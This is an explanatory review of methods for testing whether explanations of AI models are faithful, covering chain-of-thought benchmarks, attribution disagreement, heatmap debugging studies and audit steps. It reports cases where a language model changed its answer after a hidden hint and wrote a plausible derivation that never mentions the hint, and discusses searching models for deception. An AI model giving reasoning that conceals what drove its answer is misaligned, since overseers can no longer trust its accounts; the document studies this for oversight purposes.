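*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses human labels as its ground truth. Four language models wrote more than 1,000 chains of thought to answer questions about logic, general facts, mathematics and biology. Two experts labelled each one independently, discussed cases where they disagreed or were unsure, and then checked each other's labels. They found more than 300 unfaithful cases. The most common signs of unfaithfulness were skipped steps (24%) and explanations that covered only part of the evidence (20%).

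The experts' final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They reached it after discussing their disagreements and discarding cases they could not settle, so it is weak evidence of how well two people would agree working alone. Agreement also measures whether the experts' judgements were consistent, not whether they were correct. The experts could see only the text. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), which proposes another test of chain-of-thought faithfulness, warns that human judgements of this kind may be unsound because people cannot see a model's internal reasoning.

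Shen and colleagues used F1 to compare nine detection methods and two simple baselines. Language models prompted to judge the reasoning usually scored best. On logic questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, one of these judges scored 77.7 out of 100, compared with 47.9 for the method of adding mistakes and 35.4 for random guessing. Adding mistakes beat random guessing in 15 of 16 combinations of model and subject, which looks better than its results on edited models.

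F1 is a generous measure here, though, because a method can raise its score by flagging many cases. In mathematics, 26% of Qwen's chains of thought were unfaithful. Labelling every chain unfaithful would have caught all the bad cases with a precision of 26%, for an F1 of 41.3. Six of the nine methods scored lower.

The judges' success also needs caution, because a judge reads the same text as the experts and looks for similar signs, so it can agree with them even where the text gives a false picture of the model. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example in which Llama answered E to a mathematics question but switched to B after receiving a hint. It then wrote a sound-looking derivation of B that never mentioned the hint. An expert who saw only that derivation would have had no reason to call it unfaithful.

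### When a metric detects wrong answers instead

Angdembay and colleagues reanalysed the expert labels and found that 69% of the unfaithful reasoning led to wrong answers, compared with 29% of the faithful reasoning. (The original paper's counts, which covered slightly fewer cases, give 52% for the unfaithful reasoning.) A detector could therefore score well by recognising wrong answers. They tested this by using the answer key as a detector, labelling reasoning unfaithful whenever the answer was wrong. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance) for 633 cases.

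| Detector | All cases | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer key | 0.696 | 0.5 by definition | 0.5 by definition |
| Removing steps | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Language model as judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

The answer key matched or beat every detector except the judge. Among wrong answers, where most of the unfaithful reasoning occurs, no detector except the judge was clearly better than chance.

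The step-removal test deletes one step at a time and averages the change in the answer's probability. A larger change is supposed to indicate more faithful reasoning, but the AUC of 0.349 means that unfaithful reasoning usually scored higher. Correct answers with faithful reasoning had the lowest average score, 0.230, while correct answers that the experts thought the model had justified afterwards scored 0.405. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, whereas one that relies on a made-up justification cannot. They found the same reversal in reasoning influenced by hints, where the labels came from changing the input rather than from expert opinion.

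On the edited models, corruption tests were right more often than chance for one model and less often than chance for another. Without labelled examples from her own system, an auditor would not know whether to reverse the scores to correct them.

### Tasks that reveal the intermediate steps

According to Sun's thesis, Yoav Gur-Arieh, Ana Marasović and Mor Geva obtained ground truth by building tasks in which the model's output reveals which intermediate computations must have taken place. Suppose a model has to give the last digit of the year in which the author of an unnamed novel was born. If it is right on hundreds of such questions, it must be identifying the authors in some form, so an explanation that describes a different method is wrong.

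Using tasks constructed to reveal their intermediate steps avoids both the uncertainty about whether an edit worked and the experts' reliance on visible signs. Angdembay and colleagues report that in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' 2026 paper, *Faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness*, tests of metrics that alter the input or the reasoning produced AUCs below chance. The drawback, as Sun notes, is that this ground truth is tied to the constructed tasks. Few decisions about referral letters would reveal their intermediate steps in the same way.

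### Training a model to score well on one metric

Sun and colleagues approached the metrics from another direction with a framework called FaithMATE. If several metrics measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the others. They worked with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions:

1. The model writes several chains of thought for each question.
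2. One metric scores them.
3. The model trains either to imitate the highest-scoring one or to favour it over the lowest-scoring one.
4. All the metrics score the trained model's new reasoning.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions. A higher score is better except for paraphrasing, where the best score is zero.

| Trained for | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Filler tokens | Paraphrasing |
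|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler tokens | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Training a model on the filler tokens test improved its early answering score more than training on early answering did, which makes sense because both tests remove reasoning. Training on the adding mistakes test almost doubled the model's score on that test but lowered its paraphrasing score. Across all models and questions, training on one corruption test improved the score on another in 96 of 144 cases. Sun and colleagues conclude that the tests overlap in what they measure but are not interchangeable.

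They also trained models on the metric that involves making a model forget the knowledge in a step. They describe it as the more reliable target because training for it improved the other metrics more consistently than the reverse. The difference is small, so this is only weak evidence. Training for the forgetting metric improved the others in 47 of 55 cases (85%), and training for the corruption tests improved the forgetting metric in 40 of 48 (83%).

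Sun and colleagues state that they did not test whether any of the metrics is valid. Scores can rise together for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. In one of their examples, a model picked "a spa trip" as good for health while its reasoning argued against that choice. After training, the reasoning supported the choice by pointing out that rest is healthy. The new reasoning is more coherent, but it doesn't show how the model chose the answer. Training that only made a model rely more on its own text would also raise its scores on the early answering, adding mistakes and filler tokens metrics together.

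### Where the results agree

| Study | Source of ground truth | Main weakness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* | Facts changed inside the model | Some edits fail, and the explanations are artificial | No metric reliably better than chance |
| Shen and colleagues | Experts who read the reasoning | Hidden influences leave no sign in the text | Judges usually best, corruption tests mixed |
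| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Tasks whose output reveals the steps | Few real tasks have this property | Metrics that alter the input or reasoning below chance |
| Sun and colleagues | None, only agreement between metrics | The metrics may share a flaw | Gains carry over only in part |

The studies have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes the shared result more credible. Whether they used edited facts, expert labels or revealing tasks, at least some tests that corrupt the reasoning gave higher scores to the less faithful text. This is strong evidence against relying on such a test without first checking it on the model in question. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found a similar problem with one of its own new metrics. The metric clearly separated two models but ranked them in the opposite order to the one expected from what their reasoning disclosed.

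There is much less evidence in favour of any metric. Language models used as judges did best when checked against expert labels, but Zaman and Srivastava did not test them. Paraphrasing was the most consistent metric on edited models, but its F1 on Qwen's mathematics answers was 21.3, about half that of random guessing. Most models in these studies were small and dated from 2024, so a metric might do better or worse on current ones.

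The auditor can adapt the hint experiment to her own system. She would run the model several times on each letter, with and without a particular hospital's letterhead, because a language model can change its answer by chance. She would then keep the letters for which the letterhead clearly changes the usual answer. If the reasoning for those letters never mentions the hospital, it leaves out something that affected the decision. A useful metric should give that reasoning a lower score than reasoning from letters for which the letterhead makes no difference. She should compare urgent cases with urgent ones and correct answers with correct ones, so that the metric can't succeed by detecting urgency or correctness instead.

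Telling a model to pick an answer and then justify it is a poor way to create examples of unfaithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of models given such instructions, and the classifiers could not recognise unfaithful reasoning that experts had labelled. Classifiers trained on activations from models given hidden hints sometimes could, depending on the model and the source of the questions.

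## Deciding what a judgement can rest on

A metric that has passed the tests described so far measures how well an explanation represents a model, but the auditor has to decide whether the hospital may use the classifier. If the classifier relies on the metal token, a faithful heatmap will mark the token and score highly, but the classifier will still be unfit for use. She also needs to know how often people who look at explanations find such flaws.

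### What people do when explanations conflict

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. All used explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of the 25, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most said two methods disagreed when they picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave a top feature opposite signs. They did not count differences in the attribution values, because the methods use different scales.

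The team also compared six methods on a network that uses seven features to classify criminal defendants as high or low risk. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of the features were negatively correlated for several defendants.

In a separate survey, 25 researchers and engineers saw conflicting explanations of this network and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, 66.7% of the time and gradient times input only 7.0% of the time. The most common reasons were that a method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%), that its explanation matched intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the network, and choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

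Fourteen of the participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them followed personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two would use a metric. The paper reports that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, but that is only 12 of 14 people.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking whether both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, use the same reference point, and treat missing features the same way. They then suggest estimating each method's approximation error by running it with a larger budget. They treat the conflict as a real disagreement only if none of these checks explains it.

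Agreement between explanation methods does not prove that an explanation is right either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree on a wrong explanation.

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, checked whether differences between explanations match differences in behaviour. They trained 85 models on a table of house prices and 85 on a table of wine ratings, and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for house prices and 27 for wine. For a given input, SHAP ranked different features first for 10% to 12% of the pairs of models. In those cases, each model should have reacted more strongly to its own top feature than the other model did, but this failed 76% of the time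 for house prices and 66% for wine.

They also altered features that had almost no relevance according to the explanations. Between 26% and 33% of these features still shifted the prediction or the explanation by more than the allowed amount, compared with 100% when the attributions were random. The auditor's approval depends on a similar claim, that the dark area around the token does not matter. She cannot infer from two tables with 8 and 11 features how often that claim fails for heatmaps, so she would have to measure it on her own classifier.

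### Whether explanations reveal flaws

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately built flawed models in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They trained one on photographs that showed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network sorted empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned to rely on the background, which the heatmaps generally highlighted.

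For another model, they gave 10% of the training photographs the wrong label. The heatmap of a mislabelled photograph looked much the same whether the model had trained on the right label or the wrong one, with an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99. Heatmaps could therefore help find the shortcut but probably not the labelling errors.

The team then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. Depending on the heatmap method, the median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound classifier and 2 or 3 for one that relied on the background. Most testers noticed that the flawed classifier's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected classifiers with other flaws more firmly, mainly because the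 predictions were visibly wrong. An auditor who cannot diagnose pneumonia would not be able to see that a pneumonia classifier's predictions were wrong.

The auditor already suspects the token. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) instead studied flaws that nobody suspects. For example, an engineer might receive a knee-arthritis classifier without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag. The researchers trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs in which one class had a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

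To check whether a model relied on the tag, they added the tag to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the tag's class. They called a model flawed if more than 85% moved and sound if fewer than 10% did. The table shows how closely the heatmaps of tagged images resembled a map that marks only the tag, measured by SSIM.

| Method and images | Flawed model | Sound model |
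|---|---|---|
| Gradients, hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients, hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation, hand X-rays | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Gradients, knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Gradients, dog photographs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The heatmaps marked the tag fairly well when the model relied on it, but they also marked it when the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better for the model that ignored it than for the model that relied on it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a classifier uses it. The methods were also poor at revealing the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

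An engineer who does not suspect the tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the flawed and sound models' heatmaps on these images and concluded that the heatmaps would not reveal the flaw. But in their results, the SSIM between the two models' heatmaps was 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation and only 0.32 to 0.42 for the other three methods, so the heatmaps from those three did differ between the models. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations of flawed and sound models, and argues that some methods may detect unsuspected shortcuts. However, two sound models can also have different heatmaps, and an engineer with a single classifier has no sound copy to compare it with.

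The 2022 study also surveyed 200 people, some of whom received a warning about possible shortcuts. With or without the warning, people who saw only predictions gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 4 out of 5, and those who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps gave it a 3. The median fell to 2 only among people who received the warning and saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects the output.

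### A proof about SHAP and integrated gradients

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some attributions can be no better than guessing at predicting what would happen if a feature changed. The proof covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and its average score on the reference inputs. When the features act separately, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get on its own.

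For example, suppose a model has one feature, the reference input is 0 and the actual input is 1. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), however the model behaves between those inputs.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.9 | Score at 1 | Score at 1.1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

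Raising the feature above 1 increases model A's score, lowers model B's and leaves model C's unchanged, but the attribution is the same for all three. The gradient at 1 would be different for each model.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose someone uses only the attributions to choose between two claims about how a model behaves near an input. In the worst case, their detection rate is no higher than their false-alarm rate, so they do no better than if they had tossed a coin.

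The theorem has two main conditions. Some of the reference inputs must lie outside the range of changes in question, and the models considered must be flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way farther from it, as ordinary neural networks can. For a linear model, most attribution methods give the right answer.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from the attributions. In the models that the proof constructs, every complete and linear method gives the feature in question the same attribution, so the theorem does not support Sarpong and Commey's conclusion that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. They describe the theorem as showing that no method can combine completeness, linearity and a form of faithfulness. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate limit for much simpler functions with one group of correlated features, and suggests giving attributions to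 groups of features instead.

A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For one simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution did not match the direction of the score's change 25% to 50% of the time. They then trained networks on eight real datasets and tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the score, and if the score was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images. But the image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, so they are a poor guide to how the methods perform on a region the size of a metal token.

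### Testing the question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the question they care about and then answer it by running the model many times on altered inputs. To do this for the token, the auditor can take token-free X-rays that the classifier labels as healthy, paste in a token copied from a real image, and count how many the classifier now labels as pneumonia. As a control, she pastes in a meaningless patch of the same size, because any unfamiliar object might change the classifier's output.

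An auditor who can name a cue and alter it doesn't need a heatmap to find out whether the classifier relies on it. Adebayo and colleagues used essentially this method in 2022 to establish which of their models were flawed. Explanations would be most useful for revealing cues that nobody had thought of, but that is the use with the weakest evidence.

Direct tests also have limits, because traces of a hospital's scanner may be spread over the whole image, which makes them hard to add or remove. In that case the auditor can compare the classifier's accuracy at the training hospitals with its accuracy at new ones, as Zech and colleagues did. A fall in accuracy would show that the classifier is not ready for a new hospital, though it would not identify the cue.

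### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose the auditor wants to measure how well heatmaps reveal flaws. She trains 50 classifiers that rely on a planted token and 50 that do not, and confirms this with the direct test. Colleagues who do not know which is which look at the heatmaps and flag any classifier that seems to rely on something other than disease. They flag 40 of the flawed classifiers and 15 of the sound ones.

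Of the 55 flagged classifiers, 40 are flawed, or 73%. The figure is this high only because she made half of the classifiers flawed. If 10% of real classifiers have the flaw, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give these results for 1,000 classifiers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

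By Bayes' rule, a flagged classifier has a 23% chance (80/350) of having the flaw, and an unflagged one has a 3% chance (20/650).

These results support using heatmaps to decide what to test next. A flag more than doubles the chance of a flaw, which justifies a direct test but not rejection, because 77% of the flagged classifiers are sound. The absence of a flag doesn't justify certification, because hospitals that approved all 650 unflagged classifiers would approve 20 that rely on the token, and the audit doesn't cover other kinds of flaw.

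The 3% is also uncertain. With only 50 classifiers of each type, the 95% intervals are about 67% to 89% for the detection rate and 19% to 44% for the false-alarm rate. If both rates were at the unfavourable ends of their intervals, an unflagged classifier would have a 6% chance of being flawed. The result also depends on how common the flaw is assumed to be. If 30% of real classifiers had it, a flagged classifier would have a 53% chance of being flawed and an unflagged one an 11% chance.

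Real flaws may also be harder to detect than planted ones. The flawed models of Adebayo and colleagues followed the tag more than 85% of the time, while a real classifier might rely on a faint cue in only some images. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) argues that researchers have not studied thoroughly enough how to plant flaws, and that a planted cue should look natural and be easy to learn. The next table keeps the false-alarm rate at 30% and the share of flawed classifiers at 10%, but lowers the detection rate.

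| Share of flawed classifiers that people flag | Chance of a flaw if flagged | Chance of a flaw if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 23% | 3% |
| 60% | 18% | 6% |
| 40% | 13% | 9% |
| 30% | 10% | 10% |

At a detection rate of 40%, the heatmaps hardly change the original estimate of 10%, and at 30% they do not change it at all. The auditor should therefore plant several versions of the flaw, including faint tokens and tokens that only sometimes predict the label, and report the detection rate for each. Her colleagues should also choose X-rays as they would in a real audit, since they can't notice a token in images they never open.

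### Compliance rules and reporting

Seth and Sankarapu want reliable metrics to help organisations show that they comply with the law. They argue that any explanation is acceptable at present because nothing quantifies its quality. They call for metrics that are consistent, that suit each industry, and that nobody can manipulate by changing the settings. They acknowledge the objection that hospitals and banks have different needs, and suggest combining a few core benchmarks with field-specific metrics and expert judgement. The paper does not propose a particular metric or pass mark.

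Faithfulness metrics that remove features always depend on their settings, because the value that replaces a removed feature is part of what they measure. A regulator could fix the settings in advance, but a pass mark would still apply to the explanation and not to the system it describes. A classifier that relied on the token could therefore pass as long as its heatmaps highlighted the token.

EU law does not set a pass mark for explanations either. Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role. Neither article specifies a metric. The duties for high-risk systems have not started. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027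 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

Sarpong and Commey make a more modest proposal, a reporting checklist that they published in July 2026. They present it as a suggestion and not as an agreed standard. Its ten items ask researchers to state:

1. the model and the output they are explaining
2. what counts as a feature, and how they display the attributions
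3. the reference point
4. how the method treats missing features
5. the path or sampling design
6. which formal properties the method has
7. the approximation error, the number of samples and the random seeds
8. the result of a randomisation check
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the known weaknesses that apply

One of their examples is a credit-risk model with 14 columns. The sample report warns that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated, so the method underestimates their joint effect. This warning would help a reader interpret the attributions. The report also gives an infidelity of 0.012, which is hard to interpret without the infidelity of random attributions for comparison.

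A study could complete all ten items without showing how often its method finds a flaw. An auditor would also benefit from seeing the scores of random comparators and the detection and false-alarm rates on planted flaws.

The same two rates matter for system cards, the reports that AI developers publish about new models. Suppose researchers report in a system card that they searched a language model's internal features and found no sign of deception. Readers need to know how often the search finds deception planted in test models and how often it raises a false alarm. Without those rates, they cannot tell whether the result should lower an estimated 10% risk of deception to 3% or only to 9%.

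### Matching the evidence to the stakes

The auditor can put this together as follows:

1. Write down the decision, the harm if it is wrong, and what must be true of the classifier for it to be right.
2. For every cue that she can name and alter, rely on a direct test. Heatmaps can illustrate the result but should not replace it.
3. For cues that she can name but not alter, such as traces of a scanner, test the classifier on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data.
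4. Use explanations to search for cues that nobody has named. The method should have passed a randomisation check, and the metric used to choose it should score random comparators clearly lower. Each suspicious finding then goes back to step 2.
5. Set the standard of evidence by the possible harm. To decide which of several classifiers to examine first, a method that beats random comparators on average is enough. For a trial in which radiologists still read every X-ray, she should also know the method's detection and false-alarm rates on planted flaws, including faint ones. If the classifier will clear patients without a radiologist, the direct tests and the results from new hospitals should justify approval even without the heatmaps.
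6. If a heatmap and a direct test conflict, check that the altered X-rays look realistic and that the control patch had no effect. If both are true, go by the direct test.
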